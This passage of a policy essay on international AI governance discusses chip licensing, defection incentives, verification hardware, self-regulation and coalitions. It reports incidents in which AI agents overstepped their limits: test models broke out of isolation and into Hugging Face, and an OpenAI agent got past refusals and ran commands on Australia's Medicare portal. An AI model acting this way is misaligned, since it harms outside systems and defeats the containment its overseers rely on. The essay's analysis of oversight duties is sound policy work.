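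Rules of this kind would apply to every owner alike. An operating licence is a signed permission that a chip needs to run and must renew regularly, so the authority issuing it can single out one owner. If B's government issued the licences for data centres in B, it could stop a dangerous model without finding the right machines in the building. It could also withhold licences to punish a company it disliked. If a government claimed to have lost some chips, it could prove that it had stopped licensing them.

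A licence from a foreign government is a much bigger concession. If the chips already in B needed a licence from C or the United States to run, either could stop them, much as Anthropic's customers lost their models in June 2026. The Lotus judgment bars a state from exercising its power on another state's territory without permission. Lawyers might disagree about whether withholding a digital licence counts as exercising power there, especially if the owner accepted the condition when buying the chips. B would be wise to settle the question in a treaty before agreeing to such a licence.

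If a chip needs a licence from only one of five governments, it stops only when all five refuse, but if it needs licences from all five, any one of them can stop it. The first rule suits chips used by hospitals and banks, while the second might be reasonable for the very largest training runs.

| Mechanism | What the coalition gets | What a member state gets | What the chip's owner gets |
|---|---|---|---|
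| Signed updates | A way to change rules on chips already in use | Assurance that no rival can change the rules alone | The same rules as its competitors |
| Veto for each approver | Broad consent, but slow changes | The power to block new rules, if it is an approver | Protection from rules that serve one government |
| Supermajority | Faster changes | A vote, and the risk of losing it | Less certainty about future rules |
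| Expiry dates | Assurance that everyone installs updates | Regular chances to renegotiate, but dependence on others' signatures | A duty to update, and a risk that chips lock |
| Baseline ruleset | Restraint on its own members, with flaws that are hard to fix | Some computing that other members can't stop | Guaranteed small-scale and pre-approved work |
| National operating licence | Help with chips reported lost | An off-switch for chips on its territory | Permission that its government can withhold |

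Members could also restrict future rules in advance. The simplest restriction is a ratchet, which lets rules become more permissive but never stricter. Governments might use one after a serious accident, banning most large calculations and then allowing them type by type. Aarne and Petrie think subtler restrictions, such as a ban on rules that disadvantage a particular state, would be hard to express in terms a chip could check.

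### What leading and lagging states would want

A state may accept that AI is dangerous and still refuse to limit its own, because it fears falling behind a rival. Aarne and Petrie distinguish two promises that could reduce this fear.

A balance-of-power guarantee would stop any major state from getting too far ahead. Members might cap the compute or data used to train a model, though better methods would still produce more capable models within the cap. They might also cap the total compute in each country's data centres, which requires tracking chips but not flexHEG. Capping capability would be more direct but would require tests that developers can't game. States could also share their leading models, require one another's approval for large training runs, or move all frontier development into a joint project.

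A developer could share a model through "controlled deployment", sending an encrypted copy that runs only on specified chips in the other country. The recipient could use the model privately and keep it even after a quarrel, but could not copy the weights or remove the safeguards. This would have helped Anthropic's foreign customers in June 2026. But the developer could not recall a model after discovering a serious flaw unless both sides had agreed on an exception.

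A sovereignty guarantee would restrict the leading state less. That state could continue to develop AI but would promise not to use it in ways that threaten other states' security. This is narrower than a guarantee of legal independence. One version would rule out technology that undermines other states' nuclear deterrents, such as highly effective missile defence. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted limits on missile defence in their 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Another version would rule out deploying powerful non-nuclear offensive weapons that threaten others, which would also protect states without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally.

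The leader would prefer a sovereignty guarantee because it could keep most of the economic benefits of its lead. The laggard would worry about losing bargaining power later. Suppose two countries start with equal economies, and AI lets one grow by 30 per cent a year while the other grows by 10 per cent. After five years the first economy is 2.3 times the size of the second. If the first country then invents a weapon that the negotiators didn't foresee, the second has much less power to bargain over it. The laggard would therefore do better to push for a balance-of-power guarantee early, while it still has the military and economic strength to insist.

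Sovereignty guarantees would also be harder to verify. A chip can count operations, but Aarne and Petrie point out that it would have difficulty detecting whether it was controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone carried packages or bombs. In the long run, checking for unforeseen weapons could mean monitoring a country's whole research system. A leader that wants to keep its advantage may have to offer more intrusive inspection than one that accepts a cap.

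### When cheating pays

Aarne and Petrie use a simple game between two major powers to test whether an agreement would last. Each power can keep to the agreement or defect by secretly breaking it. Once one discovers that the other has defected, it also abandons the limits, and they race. The model assumes the following:

- Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side. It preserves the current balance of power and avoids the major risks.
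- Winning the race is worth *W*, while losing it is worth 0.
- The race ends in catastrophe with probability *p*, which is also worth 0 to both.
- If there is no catastrophe, the side that defected first wins with probability *q*.

The first defector can therefore expect *W*(1 − *p*)*q*, and the other side *W*(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). Neither side gains by defecting first if *W*(1 − *p*)*q* is less than 1.

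In the main text, Aarne and Petrie report that an agreement could hold if winning is worth at least 1.5 times the status quo, the first defector's chance of winning is at most 75 per cent, and the risk of catastrophe is at least 10 per cent. "At least 1.5" must be a slip, since a larger prize makes cheating more attractive, and their appendix correctly has "at most". With a prize of 1.5 and a risk of 10 per cent, the limit on the first defector's chance of winning is 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9), or about 74 per cent. At 75 per cent, defecting is worth 1.0125 times the status quo, a slight gain.

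The appendix also gives the wrong threshold for the risk of catastrophe, *p*, above which an agreement is stable whatever the defector's chance of winning. The printed condition is *p* greater than 1/*W*, but it should be *p* greater than 1 − 1/*W*. For a prize worth four times the status quo, the risk would have to exceed 75 per cent, not the 25 per cent given by the printed formula.

The table shows the highest chance of winning that a first defector could have without making defection worthwhile.

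| Value of winning | Catastrophe risk of 10% | Catastrophe risk of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 74% | 95% |
| 2 | 56% | 71% |
| 3 | 37% | 48% |

When the limit is below 50 per cent, an evenly matched state would rather race even if defecting first gave it no advantage, and better verification can't change that. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumed prize, which Aarne and Petrie chose as a compromise. They estimate that states would value winning at 2 to 10 if they wanted as much territory and as many resources as possible, and close to 1 if they mainly wanted to keep what they have. For the risk, they start from a 2023 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5 per cent or more. They double the 5 per cent because an uncoordinated race should be more dangerous and could also cause smaller catastrophes.

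A state that is far ahead is harder to persuade to join. If it has an 80 per cent chance of winning and values victory at 1.5, it should join only if the risk of catastrophe is above 17 per cent. If the risk is 10 per cent, racing is worth 1.08 to it and joining is worth 1, so the lagging state would have to offer concessions worth at least 0.08.

Aarne and Petrie think verification agreements would probably be more stable than rulesets. If one side breaks a verification agreement, the other can respond as soon as it notices, which keeps the defector's chance of winning close to 50 per cent. Under a ruleset, a state that had secretly removed the restrictions on its chips would be racing against a rival whose chips were still restricted. But members of a verification agreement would have large numbers of unrestricted chips ready for a race, so the agreement's collapse could be sudden and very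 dangerous.

The model leaves out several things that could tempt a state to cheat. It values losing to a rival at 0, no better than human extinction. If losing were worth 0.3, a state with a 70 per cent chance of winning could expect 1.03 from defecting at the same prize and risk, so it would defect, whereas in the original model it stays in. A defector with a large lead could also lower its own risk of catastrophe by slowing down and taking more care.

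Fear that the other side will defect is also missing. Suppose again that winning is worth 1.5, the risk is 10 per cent, and a first defector has a 70 per cent chance of winning, but each state has an even chance if both defect at once. A state would then do better by defecting if it thought there was more than about a 17 per cent chance that its rival was about to defect. Regular proofs of compliance could keep suspicion below that level, which is a good argument for verification even between states that both want the agreement to last.

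The game also has only two players and leaves out small breaches, such as a government refusing one inspection or studying ways around the rules without using them. It omits middle powers and users in D, although they would bear much of the damage from a race.

### Existing parts and untested designs

Several of the necessary components exist, but nobody has shown that they work together against a hostile government. The table compares the existing technology in the 2025 flexHEG studies with what an international agreement would still need.

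| Purpose | What exists | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Proving which software ran | "Confidential computing", which encrypts work inside a chip and signs a record of it; in April 2025 Nvidia's early version covered a single server | Reliable proofs across a whole training cluster that its owner may want to falsify |
| The guarantee processor | Open-source security designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra; programmable network cards | A processor that checks complex AI work without slowing it much |
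| The enclosure | Tamper-responsive cases for small cryptographic devices | A case that resists a state's experts and still lets a hot AI chip cool |
| Rules and updates | Signed updates, as on phones and other consumer devices | International approval of rulesets, and a dependable baseline |

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification or enforcement on a four-level scale: currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, and speculative. Cloud companies' billing and usage records are deployable now. Software that recognises AI training from signs such as power and network use is also deployable now and has reached 95 per cent accuracy, but only where operators cooperate. Power monitoring can already detect large computing sites, though it can't reliably distinguish AI training from climate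 simulation. Identity checks on cloud customers are near-term.

Counting operations on the chip itself still requires research and development. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for this, but engineers designed them for debugging, not for checking an owner who might cheat. Ansari finds more generally that the mechanisms treaties need most, including enforcement built into hardware, are among the least mature.

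Verification agreements are also easier because they only need enclosures that show evidence of tampering. Other states can respond once they find the tampering. Ansari recommends this standard and compares it to the IAEA's safeguards. A ruleset needs an enclosure that disables the chip before anyone can get around the rules, which is much harder to build. Governments could start with verification and decide later whether they trust the hardware enough for a ruleset.

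Either would take years to spread. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, but they estimate that chips with built-in guarantees would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace others at the frontier once a manufacturer began work. Had work started when they published in April 2025, the new chips would have displaced others between late 2028 and early 2033. Adding components to existing chips would be quicker but probably less secure. Ansari cites a longer estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for deployment, and warns that chip production may become less concentrated in the meantime. A coalition would then have to persuade more manufacturers to take part.

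Governments can shorten the wait by creating demand. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring security features in chips used for sensitive government work, or requiring them under chip export rules. Using export rules could make later cooperation harder, since other countries might see the guarantee processor as an American control device.

Countries with few chips could favour hardware rules for a different reason. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) that open-weight models give the Global South one of its few practical routes to national AI capacity. He argues that restricting them without an alternative would push users towards smuggled chips, unsupervised copies and foreign providers. He would rather let weights circulate and check their use at the chip, under an international body with a role similar to the IAEA's.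 Small countries could pool the experts needed to check chips' signed statements, as they already pool aviation inspectors.

Rules built into chips would work best for large models that need a data centre. As Gomes notes, people can run smaller open-weight models on consumer hardware, and Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt consumer chips because the burden of controlling them would outweigh the benefit. Chips sold before the rules took effect would also remain in use, although members could register them and perhaps recall some to add guarantee processors. A ruleset could stop B's next frontier training run, but it would be much less able to stop someone in B from misusing a small model on a gaming computer.

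## What firms control and who checks them

Rules built into chips can block a training run that is too large. For every run they allow, the developer still decides what to teach the model, which tools to give it, who may use it inside the company and how closely to watch it.

### Powers that stay with the developer

The schemes described so far all leave these decisions to developers. A regulator can license a training run, but the firm chooses the data and the behaviour it rewards. The firm can also use a model internally for months before selling it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

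Developers can also switch off their safeguards, sometimes for good reason. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company reduced them for internal tests of how well its models could hack. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a US company that hosts AI models.

The records of what a model did are on the developer's servers, so the developer can usually find out first that something has gone wrong. It can also shut the model down fastest. The signatories of the Paris Declaration promised to build shutdown mechanisms, but they would operate these themselves.

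In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, concedes that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks" and asks for mandatory national requirements. Britain has the same problem. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists gaps in areas including access to models, controls on internal use and training, incident reporting and the power to stop a system.

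### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model as an agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own with tools such as a web browser. The agent was researching public spending on medicine in Australia. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

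The portal refused some of the agent's requests. The agent then found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. The table also includes the public disclosure, the hearing and the government's response.

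| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw, tells the national cyber intelligence agency and takes the portal offline |
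| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it |
| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologises at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney |
| 10 November | The government accepts 18 recommendations from a review |

Some accounts, including The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), date the access to 18 June. Both dates can be right, because 4 to 5am on 19 June in eastern Australia was late morning on 18 June in California.

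OpenAI had the evidence from the first day but didn't look at it for weeks. It found the breach in a review of past agent activity begun after the Hugging Face attack. It then took at least 29 days to tell anyone in Australia, and did so through an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Kwon told the inquiry the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he also said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter to raise with technical counterparts.

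Services Australia could have closed the portal at any time, but it hadn't noticed the intrusion. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the breach might never have been discovered without the email. Ministers had the authority to ask questions but no reason to. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met Sam Altman about a week before the email arrived. Altman may not have known about the breach by then.

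The US government had legal power over OpenAI that Australia lacked, but the breach caused its damage abroad. No international body could demand a report. At the October hearings, OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that they could choose whether to notify a victim, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

In the earlier example, officials in D at least suspected that a model was dangerous and could make disclosure a condition of sale. Australia had no way to suspect this one. OpenAI had never released it, so a safety condition on products sold in Australia would not have covered it.

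### Which duty would have helped

The portal stayed open for 88 days after the breach, and a hostile attacker could have found the same flaw. The next table gives estimates of how long it would have stayed open if the firm had been under different duties. The estimates assume that the firm complied and that Services Australia still took five days to act on a warning. The 72-hour deadline comes from the European Union's rule on breaches of personal data.

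| Duty on the developer | Warning reaches Australia | Portal offline |
|---|---|---|
| None, as happened | 10 September | 15 September |
| Notify within 72 hours of discovery | 15 August | 20 August |
| Monitor agents as they run, and notify within 48 hours of a breach | 21 June | 26 June |
| Keep test agents from attacking outside systems | No breach to report | No emergency closure |

A deadline that starts when the firm discovers a breach would have saved 26 days, but it would also have given the firm a reason not to look very hard for one. Monitoring would have saved 81 days, and it seems feasible. Kwon said OpenAI now watches its models in real time during tests, which allowed it to tell the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours.

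Containment is the only duty in the table that would have prevented the breach. Developers could run research tasks on copies of websites, or let an agent read public pages but block anything that looks like an attack. Such filters will sometimes fail, so monitoring and notification are still necessary.

Notification rules also need a low enough threshold. Lehane's September post proposed a duty to give affected parties "prompt written notice" when a model gets around an organisation's security and "materially" accesses its protected systems. Under that wording, OpenAI could have argued that reading a few program files on a statistics server wasn't material, and Australian officials rated the impact as low. The post is dated 9 September. OpenAI sent its email the same day, California time, four weeks after learning of the breach.

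### FINRA and its planned AI counterpart

American brokers have regulated themselves under federal supervision since the 1930s. They now do so through FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. Firms that deal in securities with the public generally have to join and pay its fees. FINRA writes rules for their conduct, examines their records, and can fine, suspend or expel them.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. FINRA must file its rule changes with the SEC, which publishes them for comment and can block them. A firm that FINRA has punished can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. The SEC also inspects FINRA, can rewrite its rules, and can remove its directors for serious failures.

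FINRA's power comes mostly from compulsory membership. A broker can't escape a fine by resigning, because it would lose the right to serve the public. Courts also limit what a private body may do. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a broker through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering a similar, independent regulator for AI that would vet models with help from industry, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The plan stalled when a draft executive order did not get enough support inside the administration. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

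Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays further details that The Information reported from unnamed sources. The authority, whose name is tentative, would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It still appears to be at the planning stage, and nobody has set out how it would enforce its standards.

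The reported plan copies FINRA, but no government would oversee the new body as the SEC oversees FINRA, and no law would require developers to join. FINRA can expel one of its roughly 3,000 firms and carry on much as before, but a body with three founding members would lose a third of them if one left over a penalty. Competitors who agree to delay their products may also face antitrust claims. Courts have largely protected stock-market rules from such claims when the SEC supervises those rules.

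The Standards Authority could still be useful. A common form for incident reports would help every government that receives the reports, and certified auditors would have to meet some standard of competence. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, accepts a narrow role for self-regulatory bodies but argues that they cannot replace public oversight. FINRA's example supports his argument, because its strongest powers depend on a federal law and a federal agency.

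### Which government would supervise it

FINRA's members deal with American investors, who elect the government that oversees FINRA through the SEC. But most of a frontier developer's users may be abroad, and in the Medicare case the victim was a foreign government. If Washington alone supervised the Standards Authority, Australia would depend on American officials to punish an American company for harm in Australia. Those officials would have the power to do so, but less reason than if the company had broken into an American system.

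The US government might also want to keep some incidents secret. If an AI agent found a serious flaw in widely used software, American intelligence agencies might want to exploit it before anyone repaired it. A foreign hospital running the same software would want to know about the flaw at once.

Supervisors of a large international bank meet in a "supervisory college", where the bank's home supervisor takes the lead and shares information with supervisors in other countries where the bank operates. A similar college for frontier AI could let Australian, European and Japanese officials see incident reports and question the Standards Authority's examiners. The United States would keep the final decision on penalties, so this would require a much smaller transfer of sovereignty than an international regulator would. The other governments would get information that they now receive only if a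 company chooses to send it.

A government outside the college could still make membership of the Standards Authority a condition of sale. It would accept rules it had no part in writing, as countries often do with ISO standards, but it could withdraw its recognition if the Authority became too lenient.

### An American accord and evaluators inside the firm

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

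Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside the company. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to having them, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

An auditor usually checks whether a company has adequate procedures and follows them. At OpenAI, an auditor might have noticed before June that nobody was reviewing what test agents did on the internet. An embedded evaluator with access to live records might have caught the agent breaking into the portal. But OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, too many for people to read, so an evaluator would need permission to search the records with its own software.

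Whom the evaluator could tell would matter even more to Australia. If a contract allows an evaluator to report only to the company's board, a foreign victim still has to wait for the company to decide whether to tell it. The company would also choose and probably pay its own evaluators. Both pledges would be worth more to other countries if evaluators could report a breach directly to the affected government and the company couldn't dismiss them for it.

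### Who decides when to warn another country

Firms know things that governments can't easily find out. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, argues that existing government systems are not suited to detecting the risks of frontier models or judging the laboratories' precautions, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). Even with full access, few regulators could carry out a search like OpenAI's for further incidents. Information Age reports that, the week before the Sydney hearing, the company said it was using about 7,000 dedicated chips to examine 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day.

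The argument also depends on speed. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, has said that the time between detecting a software flaw and exploiting it has fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. If so, only the firm can act in time when its own agent finds a flaw. But OpenAI took 29 days to send its email, which by his figure is about seventy times as long as an attacker needs. Services Australia wasn't fast either, though it took the portal offline on the day it confirmed the flaw.

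The Medicare case therefore supports letting firms run the search and the first response, but not letting them decide whether and when to notify. A company that reports a breach invites fines, lawsuits and bad publicity, and it can always find a reason to wait for more facts. Kwon's explanation may well be sincere, but a less scrupulous company could give the same one. Anthropic told the inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found nothing similar in Australia. That may be true, but Australian officials cannot check it.

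Australia plans to make some of these choices for the companies. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes six proposed duties. Frontier developers would have to maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish their safety frameworks and respond to updated standards. A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties". The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027 and has not yet decided what counts as an incident or how quickly a firm must report it.

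The first duty would have covered OpenAI's test in June, even though the model was unreleased and the company ran it from abroad. Australia has a good legal basis for such an extraterritorial rule, because the agent changed an Australian government server. Turkey relied on a similar link in the Lotus case.

Enforcement is harder. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* quotes ministers as saying that the duties would apply to frontier companies "that wish to operate in Australia". OpenAI wants Australian customers, so it would probably comply. A laboratory with no business there could break into the same portal and have no duties under these rules. The regulator couldn't enter even OpenAI's San Francisco offices without American permission, and the US government might require a licence before foreign evaluators could examine a model.

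Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that the review also asked officials to consider a criminal offence for developers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. The AI researcher Toby Walsh favours criminal liability for the people in charge because the companies are too rich for fines to hurt them. But extradition normally requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries, so executives in California might face little risk unless American law had a similar offence.

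Harsher penalties also give firms more reason to hide incidents. The review therefore suggested protections for firms that report incidents and near misses, modelled on Australian rules that limit how officials can use information that cyberattack victims share. I think such protection should cover the report but not the underlying negligence, and a firm that reports late should lose it.

A coalition could fill the gap Australia can't fill alone. Each member would require developers on its territory to warn any other member whose systems their models had entered, whether or not the developers sold anything there. Governments accepted a comparable duty after the Chernobyl disaster. Under a 1986 convention, a state where a nuclear accident happens must promptly notify countries that the radiation might reach. For AI, the duty should fall on the firm directly, because its home government may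 not know about the incident and going through diplomats would take too long.

The warning should go to both the victim and one national office that is staffed at all hours. In Australia, the national cyber agency heard about the email four days after staff found it, and the AI Safety Institute heard four days after that. Telling a second office would also make a breach harder to keep quiet. On 18 September the head of cybersecurity at Services Australia wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the breach unless both sides agreed. He may have wanted time to secure the system, but other agencies with the same kind of old software also had reason to want the warning.

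## Membership, votes and the position of middle powers

If a coalition's members require their developers to warn one another after a break-in, the warnings reach only governments that have joined. Membership therefore determines who is protected, and the voting rules determine which members can change the terms. Both matter most to middle powers, states such as Canada or the Netherlands that have real economic or diplomatic weight but don't lead in frontier AI. They matter less to the United States and China because those countries can train their own models whether or not they join.

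### What a vote is worth

A member can have a vote that never affects a result. In the Council of the European Economic Community, which six countries founded in 1958, France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. When the Council decided by majority on a proposal from the Commission, it needed 12 of the 17 votes. The other five countries had even numbers of votes, so their total in favour was always even. If that total fell short of 12, it was at most 10, and Luxembourg's one vote could raise it only to 11. Luxembourg was therefore bound by majority decisions that its vote could never change.

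A coalition on frontier AI might give votes in proportion to compute, much as the International Monetary Fund ties votes to each member's financial quota. The table uses Song and colleagues' shares of 75 per cent for the United States, 15 per cent for China and 10 per cent for everyone else to show how each group's influence would depend on the threshold for passing a rule.

| Compute needed to pass a rule | Who has to agree | Influence of the countries with the last 10 per cent |
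|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | The United States alone | None |
| 80 per cent | The United States, plus either China or countries with another 5 per cent | They can take China's place as America's partner |
| 90 per cent | The United States and China | None |
| 95 per cent | The United States, China and countries with another 5 per cent | They can block a rule if enough of them refuse |

With an 80 per cent threshold, the smaller countries together have as much influence as China, despite having less compute. Without China in the coalition, the American share would rise to 88 per cent (75 ÷ 85), and the United States could pass any rule alone. Middle powers might be more comfortable in a coalition of friendly countries, but under this rule their votes can affect the outcome only if China is also a member.

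Middle powers would do better with a double majority. Most EU laws need the support of 55 per cent of member states representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. If a coalition of 20 countries required two-thirds of its members and two-thirds of their compute, the United States could still block anything, but so could any seven members. Washington might accept this for decisions on the format of incident reports, but it would be much less willing to let seven smaller countries block a rule on its own training runs.

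### A coalition of democracies

At the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led coalition on AI. According to The Indian Express, which relied on a CNBC report of the closed meeting, Amodei wanted partner countries to have structured access to frontier models, to exclude China from their trade in chips and critical components, and to work together against the use of AI in cyberattacks and bioterrorism. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that the United States could lead.

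Amodei had made a fuller case in an essay that month, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026), a Toda Peace Institute commentary, summarises his proposals. Governments would require outside testing of models above a compute threshold. They could block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control, or that could automate research and so accelerate those dangers. Democracies would coordinate these rules, share advanced chips with trusted partners and restrict their adversaries' access. Universal membership would be a long-term hope.

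Neither the essay, as Ryan describes it, nor the reported G7 remarks include a voting rule. The United States would have a veto in practice because it hosts most of the compute and the leading developers. Another member could refuse to apply a rule at home but might lose the access to models and chips that it joined to get. Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, would be outside the coalition, but people in member countries could still download their open-weight models.

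Ryan objects that a closed group will struggle to verify compliance and gain legitimacy. Its inspectors could visit data centres in friendly countries but not the ones its members worry about most. States that did not help write the rules would have less reason to follow them. He points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA's safeguards were meant for rivals as well as friends. The essay mentions developing countries once, as recipients of benefits, although many have weak cyber defences and hospitals that could not cope with a sudden epidemic. He wants the UN General Assembly to start work on verification and the most exposed countries to help set testing standards. He also wants a body broader than any one coalition to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

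The best reply is that a small group can start now and admit others later. Democracies could agree on tests and inspect one another's laboratories while countries negotiated a universal treaty. Only 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals in 1987. Its members restricted trade in those chemicals with non-members, and every UN member state has since joined. The nuclear precedent is also weaker than Ryan suggests, because China and France stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992, 22 years after it took effect.

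This reply works only if outsiders can join on fair terms. China joined the Montreal Protocol in 1991, after the members created a fund to help poorer countries switch to substitutes. The proposed AI coalition would deny China chips for strategic reasons, so China could not get them simply by making its laboratories safer. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had the United States and the Soviet Union as members from the beginning. If Amodei's coalition is meant to grow, its members should publish the conditions on which China could enter.

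Ryan himself raises another counter-argument, that biological and cyber capabilities have always been hard to verify. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, and the negotiations collapsed. He takes this as a reason to start designing verification early. The collapse also suggests that broad membership is not enough to secure verification, since all the major powers already belonged to the convention.

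Amodei has since proposed measures that include rivals. ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) quotes his speech to the UN Security Council on 23 September. He suggested beginning with narrow agreements that every member could support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons. States would then develop common tests, ways to check one another's promises, and a system for reporting incidents that threaten global security. A coalition of democracies could take part in all of this without giving China any chips.

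### An agreement between Washington and Beijing

An agreement between the United States and China would include the home governments of nearly all the leading developers, and either country could block a rule. Under the draft superintelligence treaty, the two could also amend the terms for every other member, but their actual negotiations have produced nothing close to that.

President Trump and President Xi met in Washington in September 2026. According to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, with the next exchange due by November. They also agreed to establish a channel for reporting incidents. Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He added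 that a country with a lead of a year or more doesn't open up its technology to a rival, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a slightly broader plan. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. This could be quite valuable, since each government would learn what the other looks for without either having to hand over a model.

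The two presidents met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decisions that AI makes. But The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes a narrower version from the same interview, that no "major military operation" should begin without a person involved. That might allow a drone to choose its own target in a small raid. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported more vaguely that Xi said the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

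Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. The understanding goes further than President Biden and Xi's agreement in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. It doesn't affect how either country trains or tests civilian models.

The full summit of APEC, which has 21 member economies and takes no binding decisions, added little. ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026) reports that the leaders' text merely commended APEC's efforts to advance discussions about AI, although observers had expected China to push for regulation. Trump told the other leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence',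 Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Yet Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him as saying after the summit that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Trump may see no contradiction if he means rules that the two countries would make by themselves.

Disputes over chip exports remain, and Presidents Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

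An agreement between the United States and China could make other countries safer without giving them any say. The channel for reporting incidents would connect only those two governments. If a Chinese AI agent broke into an Australian hospital's computer systems, China could warn the United States without telling Australia.

Middle powers have changed a superpower draft before. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to an 18-nation committee in Geneva. Mexico wanted nuclear powers to have a duty to negotiate disarmament, and Italy did not want the treaty to last indefinitely. The final text included the duty to negotiate and let members decide after 25 years whether to extend the treaty. The superpowers made these concessions because they needed countries without nuclear weapons to sign. A US-China agreement that restrained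 only American and Chinese developers would need no other signatures, so other countries would have less to bargain with. They would have more if the agreement depended on controlling chips, because Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have to cooperate.

### The September call and the United Nations

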